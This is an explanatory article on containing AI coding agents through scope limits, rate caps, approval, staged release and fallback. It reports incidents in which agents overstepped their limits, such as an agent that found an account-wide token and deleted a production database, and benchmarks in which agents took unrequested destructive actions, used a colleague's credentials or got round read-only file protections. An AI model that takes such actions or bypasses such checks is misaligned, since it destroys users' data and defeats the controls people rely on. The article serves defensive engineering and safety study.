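# Limiting the damage AI coding agents can do: bounded scope, rate limits, approval thresholds, staged release and fallback

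## How coding agents work and where their faults cause damage

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, editing them and running commands until it has finished a coding task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent inside the Cursor editor. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent may then work for minutes or hours with little supervision. It may generate code that breaks once customers use it, or a command that destroys data as soon as it runs. The term "faulty generation" covers both, whatever the cause. No current model is free of such faults, so the people who deploy agents have to limit how much damage a single fault can do. Engineers call the systems, data and users that a fault can harm its "blast radius".

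### The agent's loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle that OpenAI's Codex runs. Codex first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may request, a note on the current folder and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". After a tool call, Codex runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call, and one user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

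Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The developer specified none of these steps. The agent chooses each one based on the output of the step before. This makes the tool useful, but it also means that nobody can write down in advance what a session will do.

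The model only produces text. A separate program, the harness, reads and edits files and runs commands, so it is one place where software can block an action. By default, though, the harness has most of the developer's own permissions. Anthropic tells users that Claude Code can run any command they could run themselves, which in practice includes using passwords and access tokens stored on the same disk. Many agents also reach databases and cloud services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting outside tools to a model.

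### From the developer's machine to the users

Suppose a developer asks for a discount field on a checkout page. The agent writes the code on a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect anyone else's copy. The developer or the agent then proposes to merge the edits into the shared code. GitHub calls this proposal a pull request and Meta calls it a diff; "change" covers both here. The proposal triggers automated tests, which run the new code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A colleague then reviews the edits and, if they look right, approves the merge. During deployment, a build server packages the code and installs it, usually first in staging, a rehearsal copy of the system, and then in production, the live system that customers use.

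Some faults get past staging and cause failures in production. Help Net Security's *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development* (2026) reports on a survey in which 97% of respondents had seen production failures that staging cannot reliably catch, including network faults, different resource quotas and failed permission policies. LocalStack, the company behind the survey, sells test environments and so has a commercial interest in this result. Still, the causes are ordinary, and developers could not remove them by taking more care on their own machines.

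For this reason, many teams add a stage between deploying code to production and releasing it to all users. A feature flag is a switch in running software that turns a piece of code on or off without a new deployment, so the discount field can sit in production switched off, then go live for 1% of customers. In a canary release, a whole new version handles a small share of traffic while engineers compare it with the old one. If the comparison goes badly, the team rolls back the change, returning the code or data to an earlier working state. Code is usually easy to roll back, but data may not be. Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute, dar poate crea probleme* points out that reverting an update can cause new problems if the update also altered a database.

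Google Cloud's outage of June 12, 2025 shows the damage that skipping these steps can do. In the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes, Google traced the failure to a change that had neither proper error handling nor a feature flag. Someone then inserted policy data with blank fields, the system copied it around the world within seconds, and the servers that read it crashed in every region.

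### Two routes to damage

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent ran in Cursor on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and its task concerned only the staging environment, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. When it ran into a credentials problem, it found an access token for Railway, the company that hosted the database, and sent Railway one request to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds, according to a post by the founder quoted in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026). Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some of PocketOS's customers could not find the records of people arriving to collect their rental cars.

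Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the host. The token gave access to the whole account, although Railway offered tokens with narrower access. Railway's dashboard delayed every deletion by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but the API that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway recovered all the data, although early news reports had described the loss as permanent. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

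The agent at PocketOS took an overeager action, meaning that it went beyond what the user had authorised while trying to complete a harmless task. There was no pull request, no test run and no edits for a colleague to review, so the usual checks between a branch and customers did not apply. Other cases are similar. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes an engineer who was updating a new website with Claude Code when it began to tear down a live site, including a database with years of course material. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

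A fault can also pass along the whole path and cause damage later. Moonwell, a lending service on public blockchains, relies on an oracle, a component that supplies the price of each asset that borrowers have pledged. In February 2026 a change to the oracle left out a multiplication. As Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* explains, the new code used the exchange rate between a token called cbETH and ether, about 1.12, as cbETH's price in dollars. The real price was around $2,200. The error made the borrowers' collateral appear almost worthless, so traders could seize it for almost nothing, which left Moonwell with $1.78 million in debts that no collateral covered.

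This change had passed every check. GitHub's Copilot and a person both reviewed the four files, and Copilot left four comments. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, 99.1% of the votes in Moonwell's governance poll were in favour. None of the tests compared the price with a plausible range. Monitoring detected the error quickly and the team capped new borrowing, but correcting the oracle required a five-day vote and waiting period that nobody could bypass.

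The agent's role in this is less certain than the headlines suggest. The commit message lists Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author, but that does not establish that the model wrote the faulty line. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* notes that the auditor who first blamed Claude later conceded that senior developers could have made the same mistake. The cause of Amazon's retail outages in March 2026 is even less clear. Harvey (2026), in *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website*, cites an internal note that linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes"; Amazon replied that none involved AI-written code, and that in one case an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated wiki. The dispute over authorship matters less when setting limits, because a test of the price range would have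 stopped Moonwell's error whether a person or a model wrote it.

The two routes call for different controls. Tighter permissions would not have helped Moonwell, because its contributor was supposed to edit those files. A canary release could not have helped PocketOS, which was not releasing anything. The table shows where each of the five kinds of control acts on the path.

| Control | Where it acts | Against a harmful action in the session | Against faulty code that ships |
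|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | On the files, commands, networks and credentials the agent can use | Keep valuable systems out of reach | Keep the agent out of sensitive code, but do little about errors in permitted code |
| Caps on amount and speed | On the agent's actions and on the flow of changes | Cut off a run of bad actions, though not the first one | Hold the number of changes to what tests and reviewers can absorb |
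| Human approval | Before a single action, or before a merge | A person can refuse the command | A reviewer can reject the change |
| Staged release | Between merge and the full set of users | No effect | Fewer users meet the fault before someone notices |
| Fallback | After a check fails or the system hits a limit | Backups and delayed deletion restore data | A flag or rollback restores the old behaviour |

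The separation between the columns holds only while the agent cannot put its own work into production. An agent with permission to merge and deploy can ship faulty code mid-session without any review. *Balancing speed and safety*, a set of controls from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, therefore recommends protecting the main branch so that merges require approval, and running agents in an environment that blocks direct writes to it.

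### Limits in the prompt and limits in software

The PocketOS agent had written rules. When the team confronted it afterwards, it quoted one that prohibited destructive or irreversible commands in git, the program that records versions of code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. An agent's explanation of its own failure is weak evidence about why it acted, because the explanation is also generated text. But the rule covered git commands, and the agent had deleted the database with a web request to a hosting company, so following the rule exactly would not have protected the data.

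A limit in a prompt is text in the model's input. It makes some replies more likely than others, but no program checks the outcome. Long sessions weaken it further. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the conversation nears that maximum, the harness replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. Even a small lapse rate can make a breach likely over many steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a model keeps to a rule in 99.9% of the steps where it applies, and that its lapses are independent. Over a thousand such steps, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

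An enforced limit sits outside the model, in software that inspects the tool call or controls what the call can reach. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with explicit rules, calls one such arrangement "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The model suggests an action, and executable rules allow it, refuse it with a reason or narrow it. In the PocketOS case, Railway would have rejected the same request if the agent's token had been valid only in staging.

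Enforcement covers only the actions that pass through it. Codex runs its shell tool in a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine restricts what a program can reach. Bolin notes that tools connected through MCP fall outside that sandbox and have to supply their own limits. Pinto, Camargo and colleagues learned that blocking a file-deletion tool achieves nothing while the agent can delete files from the shell, as they describe in *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026). Anyone judging whether a limit is adequate should ask how else the agent could produce the same effect.

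Written rules are still useful. AWS advises security teams to give every agent a short file of them, because a model that starts from secure defaults leaves fewer faults for later checks to catch. It also warns that the file guarantees nothing without a gate that blocks offending code. That seems about right, since a prompt is enough for a preference between testing libraries, but a ban on deleting production data also needs enforcement outside the prompt.

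### What agents change

Most of these controls are older than language models, but agents change how much the controls have to handle. Least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires, has been part of computer security since the 1970s. Feature flags and canary releases developed alongside continuous delivery, the practice of keeping software ready for release at any time and shipping it in small steps. Jez Humble and David Farley's book popularised continuous delivery in 2010.

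The most obvious difference between a coding agent and a human developer is speed. In September 2026 Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. That is about 466 files a second, so a developer who took ten seconds to notice and stop it would have lost more than 4,600. Abdelwahab adds that a person who realises they have made a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and may make the damage worse by trying to repair it.

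Agents can also add faults simply by increasing the volume of code. According to AWS, a single agent can open dozens of pull requests in an afternoon. In LocalStack's survey, 65% of respondents said their teams produced at least twice as much code as before they adopted AI, and 32% said at least five times as much. Even if an agent codes as well as the people it helps, twice as many changes will contain twice as many faults. Google's 2025 DORA survey of nearly 5,000 respondents is consistent with this. According to Playtech, the survey found that AI use was associated with faster delivery and less stable software, but did not show that AI-written code itself fails more often.

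*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. This crude figure deserves some caution because it doesn't measure the failure rate per change, and over a long enough period nearly every organisation has had outages because of human code too.

The least familiar difference is repetition. AWS warns that an agent can spread one flawed pattern across many repositories (separate stores for the code of a company's projects) before anyone notices it. If twenty repositories contain the same generated date-handling function, they can all fail on the same day from the same input, whereas twenty teams writing their own would make different mistakes that surface at different times. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may miss the same case. However, engineers who find the flaw in one repository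 can then search for it in the others.

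## Estimate the damage before setting limits

How strict an agent's limits should be depends on what its failures would cost. An agent that draws internal sales charts and an agent that edits a payment system may make mistakes equally often, but they don't need the same controls. A rough estimate of the expected loss helps to show which controls are worth paying for:

L = λ(p·e·N·h·T + q·I)

L is the expected loss per day. The first term in the brackets covers shipped faulty code that the team later reverses. The second covers irreversible losses while the agent works, such as deleting a database and its backups. The table's values are for an invented company that sells an online service.

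| Symbol | Meaning | Value at the invented company | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | Changes per day | 100 | Caps on amount and speed |
| p | Chance that a change carries a fault past all checks | 0.01 | Tests and human review before a merge |
| e | Share of users exposed to the fault | 1 | Staged release |
| N | Number of users | 100,000 | None of the controls |
| h | Cost of one exposed user-hour | $0.05 | A fallback that keeps part of the service working |
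| T | Hours until the team reverses the change | 2 | Monitoring, feature flags and rollback |
| q | Chance, per change, of an irreversible loss | 0.0001 | Scope limits and approval of single actions |
| I | Size of that loss | $1,000,000 | Scope limits and backups |

A faulty change at this company affects all 100,000 users for two hours and costs five cents per user per hour, or $10,000. The company ships a hundred changes a day and one in a hundred is faulty, so it loses $10,000 a day on average. An irreversible loss costs a hundred times as much but is a hundred times rarer, so it adds another $10,000 a day on average. The company can therefore expect to lose $20,000 a day, or $200 per change. A check that costs more than $200 per change can't pay for itself, even if it prevents every loss.

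Because the quantities multiply, halving one halves its term. The company could save $5,000 a day by reversing bad changes in one hour instead of two, or by catching half of the faults that now get through. Doing both would save $7,500 a day rather than $10,000, because the second improvement applies to a loss that the first has already halved. Halving λ would save $10,000 a day, since λ multiplies both terms, but the company would also get half as many changes.

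Staged release lowers e but doesn't change the second term, because losses like the one at PocketOS happen before there is any code to release. Even if staged release cut the first term to zero, the invented company would still lose an average of $10,000 a day.

A company whose software moves money or overwrites records should add a third term for irreversible losses from shipped code, which staged release does reduce. Moonwell shipped its wrong price in an ordinary reviewed change, but rolling back the code would not have recovered the money.

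### Where the numbers come from

A company can take most of these values from its own records. For example, it can get T from its incident log and h from lost sales, refunds and support costs. Estimating λ and p takes more care.

λ depends on what the company counts. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, summarises a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers in which autonomous agents raised the number of commits (saved sets of edits) by 180%, but the number of releases by only 30%. Faults reach users through releases, whereas an agent can delete something at any point in its work. If the invented company's volumes rose by the same percentages, its first term would grow to $13,000 a day. The second might grow to $28,000, if the risk of deletion follows commits. A single λ hides this difference, so a company that is expanding its use of agents should track both counts.

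To estimate p, a team can divide the number of changes that needed a rollback or an urgent repair by the total number of changes. It should do this separately for code from people and code from agents. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, counted the new security warnings that an automated scanner raised per 1,000 added lines. There were 0.12 when people wrote the code alone, 0.15 when they shared the work with an agent and 0.47 when the agent wrote everything. This doesn't show that p is about four times higher for agent code, because a scanner warning isn't a production failure, and people who let an agent write everything may already be working on less careful projects.

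### What the average leaves out

Faults with a shared cause, like the date function copied into twenty repositories, arrive together, but the formula treats them as if they arrived one at a time. The average number of faults can stay the same, since twenty faults every twenty days is still one a day. But the team has twenty repairs to make at once, so T rises and the real loss exceeds the estimate.

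An average also hides the worst case. The invented company can budget for faulty changes, which cost it about $10,000 on a typical day. Its irreversible losses are zero on about 99 days in 100 and $1,000,000 on the other. Over 30 days, or 3,000 changes, the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − 0.9999^3,000, or about 26%. If the company has $500,000 in the bank, it may not survive the first one. It should decide how large a single loss it can bear and keep I below that, whatever its estimate of q.

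A company will rarely have much evidence for its estimate of q. When an event has not happened in n attempts, the statistical "rule of three" puts the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its probability at about 3/n. The invented company makes 10,000 changes in 100 days. If none of them causes an irreversible loss, q could still be as high as 0.0003 and the second term as high as $30,000 a day. To show that q is no higher than 0.0001, the company would need 30,000 changes without a loss, which would take 300 days, and by then it will probably have moved to a newer model.

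### How often agents overstep in benchmarks

Benchmarks produce evidence faster, because researchers can put an agent in the same risky situation hundreds of times without risking real damage. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents OverEager-Gen, a benchmark that measures overeager actions on harmless tasks. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, looks obsolete but holds the only copy of the production credentials. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

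Every scenario contains traps, which are specific actions that the user has not authorised. Software detects them from a log of the agent's commands and tool calls and from snapshots of the files before and after the run. A run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one trap. Qu and colleagues removed uninformative scenarios by comparing three scripted styles of behaviour: cautious, moderate and overeager. They kept a scenario only if an agent could finish the task without triggering a trap and the overeager script triggered more traps than the cautious one. This left 500 scenarios, which they used for about 7,500 runs with four products and six models.

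They also tested the effect of stating the limits in the prompt, using two versions of 76 scenarios that differed only in whether they included a block of text setting out what the user consented to. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the block and 17.1% without it. With Sonnet 4.6, it overstepped in 3.9% of runs with the block and 15.8% without it. This suggests that developers can prevent many oversteps by writing a few lines about scope. It also means that a benchmark that spells out the scope in every prompt would make agents look safer than they are with the short requests people usually type.

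The size of the effect is less certain because the 76 scenarios were hand-picked. When Qu and colleagues randomly varied the wording, files and number of distractions across the larger set, the difference for Claude Code on GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

How often agents overstepped depended heavily on the product. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which continue without asking by default, overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. With the same model, Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% in OpenHands to 27.7% in Claude Code. The permission gate was disabled in these runs, so the rates reflect what the agents do when nothing stops them. The rates are probably a little high. When a person rechecked 50 runs, the automatic rules had missed no oversteps, but only 76%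 of the runs they flagged were actual oversteps.

Some of the same researchers then built *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that searches for scenarios in which agents overstep. Across four products and five models, 19.51% of its 10,000 runs were overeager. SNARE tests each of 24 types of overstep a minimum number of times, then spends the rest of its budget on the kinds of scenario that have triggered the most oversteps so far. It also adds pressure, such as a note that a demo starts in five minutes, a message supposedly forwarded from a senior executive, or a bait file containing a password. The researchers therefore call the result an elicitation rate, not the rate in normal use.

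OpenHands did worst in SNARE, overstepping in 36% of runs on average, against 11% to 16% for the other three products. With Sonnet 4.6, its rate was 42.8%, compared with 1.1% in the other benchmark. One likely reason for the difference is that SNARE also counts any file the agent adds or deletes without a request, including files a user might not mind. Neither benchmark is enough to conclude that OpenHands is safe or unsafe. In both, the product around the model mattered more than the model. In SNARE, the product accounted for 56% of the explained variation in rates and the model for 21%, with the rest due to particular combinations of the two. So a company should test the combination it plans to use, with its own permission settings.

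Agents also overstep on tasks that contain no bait. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, gave agents about 7,400 plain jobs from 115 real code repositories, such as completing a function, moving it to another file or running it. They measured 11 kinds of misbehaviour. Some of their most striking figures say little about damage. The highest, 98.5%, is the share of cases in which one agent read too few or too many of the files around its task. The rates that matter for q are much lower and depend heavily on the task:

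| Task | Runs with an unrequested file deletion | Runs with unnecessary changes to the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Write code | 0% to 0.5% | 0% to 10% |
| Delete or move files and functions | 3.5% to 24% | 1% to 15.5% |
| Run or test a function | 0% to 3.5% | 0.5% to 53% |

The ranges cover ten combinations of agent and model, most of them with models from 2025. Many of the deletions in the middle row happened when the user asked the agent to remove a file that didn't belong and the agent removed the wrong one. Version control can usually restore such a file, so few of these losses would be permanent. But the pattern is still useful for setting limits, because an agent that only writes functions needs much less protection against deletion than one that reorganises folders.

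Do and colleagues also tested ways to reduce misbehaviour. Written rules in the prompt barely changed the average rate, which went from 12.8% to 13.0% in one agent and from 18.2% to 17.0% in another. The averages fell to 6.1% and 12.3% when they combined rules with narrow tools, such as one that can edit only a single function, and offered the agent only the narrow tools that suited its task. The second agent still had its general file editor and shell, and sometimes used them to make changes nobody had requested.

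### From benchmarks to ordinary work

None of these percentages can be used as q in the formula, because researchers build their scenarios around a hazard and most ordinary tasks contain no such hazard. The rate of harm in ordinary work depends on both how often a task contains a hazard and how often the agent then causes harm. Benchmarks such as OverEager-Gen and SNARE measure only how often the agent causes harm when a hazard is present.

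*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes offline reconstructions of 96 reported incidents, nearly all paired with a version that lacked only the suspected cause, or hazard. In one of the incidents, from July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. In the reconstruction, the project's tests used the production database, so an agent that ran the tests to check its work wiped the records. Current models wiped them in about half of the sessions. In the matching version, the tests used a temporary database, and no session lost any records. Across all the incidents, five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it.

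Suppose the invented company's agent causes an irreversible loss in 20% of the tasks where a hazard of this kind is present. Its q of 0.0001 then implies a hazard in one change out of 2,000, or about one every 20 days. The company could halve q by using a model that makes the mistake half as often, or by removing half of the hazards, for example by giving tests their own database. Removing hazards would still help after the company changes models.

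Newer models do better on some of these tests. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on 63 of the rebuilt incidents, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. In an OpenAI test of difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The simulation is probably the better guide for a company's planning, since its tasks came from real work and the rate fell by half rather than to zero.

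Progress is uneven, though, and the situation can matter more than the model. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a second model continue it in the role of the user and the computer. They tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three situations:

- When the agent's own credentials failed and a colleague's lay nearby, the models used the colleague's in 1% to 6% of sessions. In some sessions the agent never came across the colleague's credentials, so the true rate given the opportunity is higher.
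- When the user only asked questions, the models edited files in 6% to 31% of sessions.
- When a file that the task required was read-only, they got around the protection in 87% to 94%.

An agent could reasonably mistake a read-only file for a permissions error, so Lim and Neo repeated the last test with a written project rule against editing such files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the protection entirely, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, 2026) goes further, with 30 security-testing tasks that an agent can complete only by leaving the stated scope. Eight models stayed within scope between 34.4% and 86.7% of the time. These results show how agents behave when a rule blocks their goal, but they give almost no indication of how often agents at a given company will face that conflict.

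Data from ordinary use, by contrast, covers real tasks but misses oversteps that nobody noticed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 38.3% of the episodes the agent had broken an explicit instruction. In 10.2%, or about eight episodes per hundred sessions, it had gone beyond the task on its own initiative. Of all the episodes, 90.5% wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. The remaining 9.5% is a poor measure of serious harm, because a model labelled the episodes and its severity ratings matched those of human experts only 64% of the time.

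Anthropic reports a much smaller number for its model Claude Mythos 5.1. Its monitoring found one group of oversteps, all aimed at completing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That limit matches the invented company's q, but the two rates count different things. A completion is a single reply from the model, and one change may take a hundred of them. If it does, a rate of 0.01% per completion means that about 1% of changes would involve such an overstep, though very few of those would destroy anything.

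A company therefore has to plan with a range for q. The second term is $1,000 a day if the true value is a tenth of the invented company's figure, and $100,000 a day if it is ten times that figure. Some decisions are the same across the whole range. For example, an engineer might need a day or two to replace the agent's all-purpose access token with one that works only in staging. If that prevented most of the irreversible losses, it would probably pay for itself within a week or two even at the lowest value of q.

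## Limit the files, commands and credentials the agent can use

Scope limits mainly affect the second term of the formula by making irreversible losses rarer and smaller. A team can set them in six steps: listing what the task needs, issuing a separate credential, restricting the agent's writes and network access, keeping the agent on its own branch, rejecting changes to undeclared files, and protecting the tests and settings that the other limits rely on.

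### List what the task needs

Take the discount field on the checkout page again. Before the session starts, the developer can write down what the agent has to read, change and reach:

| Resource | The task needs | The task does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Write access to the checkout folder, read access to the rest of the project | Other projects, the developer's personal folders |
| Commands | The test runner, the code formatter, git | Tools for deployment or database administration |
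| Network | The company's own store of software packages | The open internet, the hosting company's API |
| Credentials | A login for a test database | Anything valid in production |

Writing a separate list for every task is precise but slow. If the invented company spent five minutes on a list for each of its 100 daily changes, the lists would take more than eight hours a day. A few standard profiles would cover most tasks, such as one for ordinary features and another for database changes. Each profile will allow more than any single task needs, so the company should at least keep production access out of the common ones.

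The team also has to decide whether to allow or block anything it forgot to list. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 16 of 21 agent products let users configure scope as of April 2026, but the products have opposite defaults. Aider has no sandbox, while Codex works in a container without network access. An open default, which allows anything unlisted, interrupts work less often, but an omission can go unnoticed until something breaks. Under a closed default, an omission interrupts the work for a few minutes. That favours a closed default wherever the agent could reach production.

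Closed lists tend to grow, however, because users click "always allow" to end an interruption. Wang, Li and Tian found no product with a principled way of narrowing the scope again. Permissions that expire at the end of the session would prevent some of this growth.

The agent also needs an acceptable way to stop when its permissions don't cover the task. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) recommends letting the agent request a review when it lacks a permission, because forcing it to produce a result encourages guessing. The models that Lim and Neo tested usually worked around a read-only file when the task required editing it, so the instructions should make clear that the agent should leave a task unfinished rather than bypass a limit.

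### Issue a separate credential

The quickest way to connect an agent to other systems is to let it use the developer's login. The agent then has every permission the developer has, and the logs list its actions under the developer's name. AWS recommends giving each server that connects the agent to tools its own credential with fewer permissions. This takes longer to set up, but the company can then revoke the credential without locking the developer out, and can identify the agent's actions in the logs.

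Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, limits access to credentials. The user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, and the agent's virtual machine receives only a reduced token for that session.

Giving an agent a narrow credential does little good if it can also find a broad one. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had created the account-wide Railway token only to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of the company's services. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent found the token in a file unrelated to its task, and Crane had not known that the token could also delete production data. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Railway's narrower tokens cover one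 workspace or one project, and users can limit a project token to a single environment.

Abdelwahab describes these levels as restricting which part of an account a token can reach, not which operations it can perform. A token for managing production domains might therefore have been able to delete production data even at the narrowest level. PocketOS would have needed both to choose a narrower type of token and to store it where the agent could not read it.

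The same request also removed the backups from view. Before the recovery, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs) described a three-month gap that the company was filling by hand from payment histories, calendars and emails. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the restoration took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive and Crane were in direct contact. By then more than 30 hours had passed since the deletion. PocketOS lost more than a day of normal operation, and it avoided losing three months of records only because of backups it did not control.

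Amazon had a smaller failure of the same kind in December 2025, which interrupted Cost Explorer, the AWS service customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times based its account on four people familiar with the matter. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises that account, in which engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make some changes, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that Amazon's AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and that no second person had to review what they did.

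Amazon blamed user error, saying that someone had misconfigured a role (a named set of permissions) and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It called the interruption brief, without giving a duration, and said that it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident entirely false. According to Engadget, Amazon said that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the employee had broader permissions than expected.

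AWS never made its internal report public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so outsiders cannot determine how much Kiro contributed. By both accounts, though, the permissions were too broad. If Kiro had worked under its own role, without the right to delete a live environment, AWS's systems would have blocked the deletion whether Kiro or the engineer proposed it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

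Suppose 80% of the invented company's irreversible losses would come from tasks that never needed production access. Giving those tasks credentials that work only in staging would cut q from 0.0001 to 0.00002 and the second term from $10,000 to $2,000 a day. The chance of at least one irreversible loss in 30 days would fall from 26% to about 6%.

The remaining tasks need production access, so the company has to reduce the size of the loss they could cause. If it kept customer data in ten separate databases of equal value and let each credential open only one, the largest loss would fall from $1,000,000 to about $100,000, which a company with $500,000 in the bank could survive.

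### Confine writes and network access

A credential limits what the agent can do on other systems, but the operating system has to restrict the agent directly to protect the developer's own disk.

At first, Claude Code let the agent read files freely and asked the user to approve every write, shell command and network connection. Anthropic then added a sandbox that uses isolation features of macOS and Linux. Inside it, the agent can read files and write within the project's folder, but the sandbox blocks network access by default. Anthropic reports that approval prompts fell by 84%.

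This figure comes from the product's maker and measures interruptions, not accidents. It is still relevant to the usual objection that strict limits slow people down, because a firm boundary let the agent do most of its work without asking and left users with fewer prompts to judge.

The sandbox has to hide credentials as well as restrict writes. An agent that can read the whole disk can find a token like the one at PocketOS, so a team should block the agent from reading folders that hold such files. The team should also check what can disable the sandbox. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines whether each command is sandboxed, so a careless approval can let a command run outside it.

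A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system, provides a stronger boundary. In Claude Cowork, the virtual machine can access only the folder the user selects and a settings folder. Anthropic offers three kinds of folder access: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. An agent that only writes functions could do its job without deletion rights, although it could still overwrite a file's contents.

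A virtual machine isolates the agent more strongly than a sandbox, but it causes practical problems. Cowork was unusable when its virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside and left only code execution inside. The isolation also kept out the software companies use to detect attacks on their computers, so administrators have to collect logs afterwards instead. Developers who work with local databases and tools will usually find a sandbox more practical. A virtual machine is easier to justify for long sessions that nobody is watching.

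Mandl and colleagues compared how several products set these limits, based on the vendors' documentation in October 2026. The table combines their findings on three of the products with Anthropic's description of its sandbox.

| Product | Limit on what the agent can reach | Check on what it does |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A separate sandbox, with writes only in the workspace and no network by default | Permission modes, rules and scripts decide which actions run without a prompt; some critical deletions never get automatic approval |
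| Codex | A sandbox mode sets the technical reach | An approval policy decides which actions need confirmation; tool calls with a "destructive" label always do |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | An isolated branch with restricted network access | Pull-request review; the agent cannot approve or merge its own work |

Claude Code and Codex can use the developer's real working environment, so their safety depends largely on how the developer configures them. Copilot's cloud agent works away from the developer's machine and cannot find tokens stored there, but the main check on its work comes only when somebody reviews the finished change. A company that chooses Copilot therefore needs reliable reviewers, while one that chooses Claude Code or Codex also needs to manage the settings on every developer's computer. Claude Code's sandbox is separate from its permission modes, so choosing a cautious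 mode does not mean the sandbox is on.

Most tasks need some network access, if only to download packages, so the team lists the addresses the agent may reach. Anthropic learned from a containment failure that permitting an address lets the agent use every function available there. In the PocketOS case, a ban on all network access would have stopped the deletion. But if the agent had needed Railway's API for its work in staging, the team would have permitted that address, and the request to delete production data would have gone to the same place. Only limits on the token's permissions could then have blocked the deletion while allowing the staging work.

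Entries should therefore be as narrow as the task allows. AWS suggests sending package downloads through a private registry that holds only vetted packages, so the agent doesn't need the public internet for them. Teams should also be wary of filters they have written themselves. In Anthropic's products, the established isolation software held up, but a network filter Anthropic had written itself failed.

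Commands, like addresses, need limits. The Brazilian company Zup built an internal coding agent called CodeGen, with separate tools for reading files, editing them and running shell commands. Pinto and colleagues call the shell the most useful tool and the most dangerous. A team can switch the shell off, block particular commands in a configuration file or require approval for every command. CodeGen also records every command that runs.

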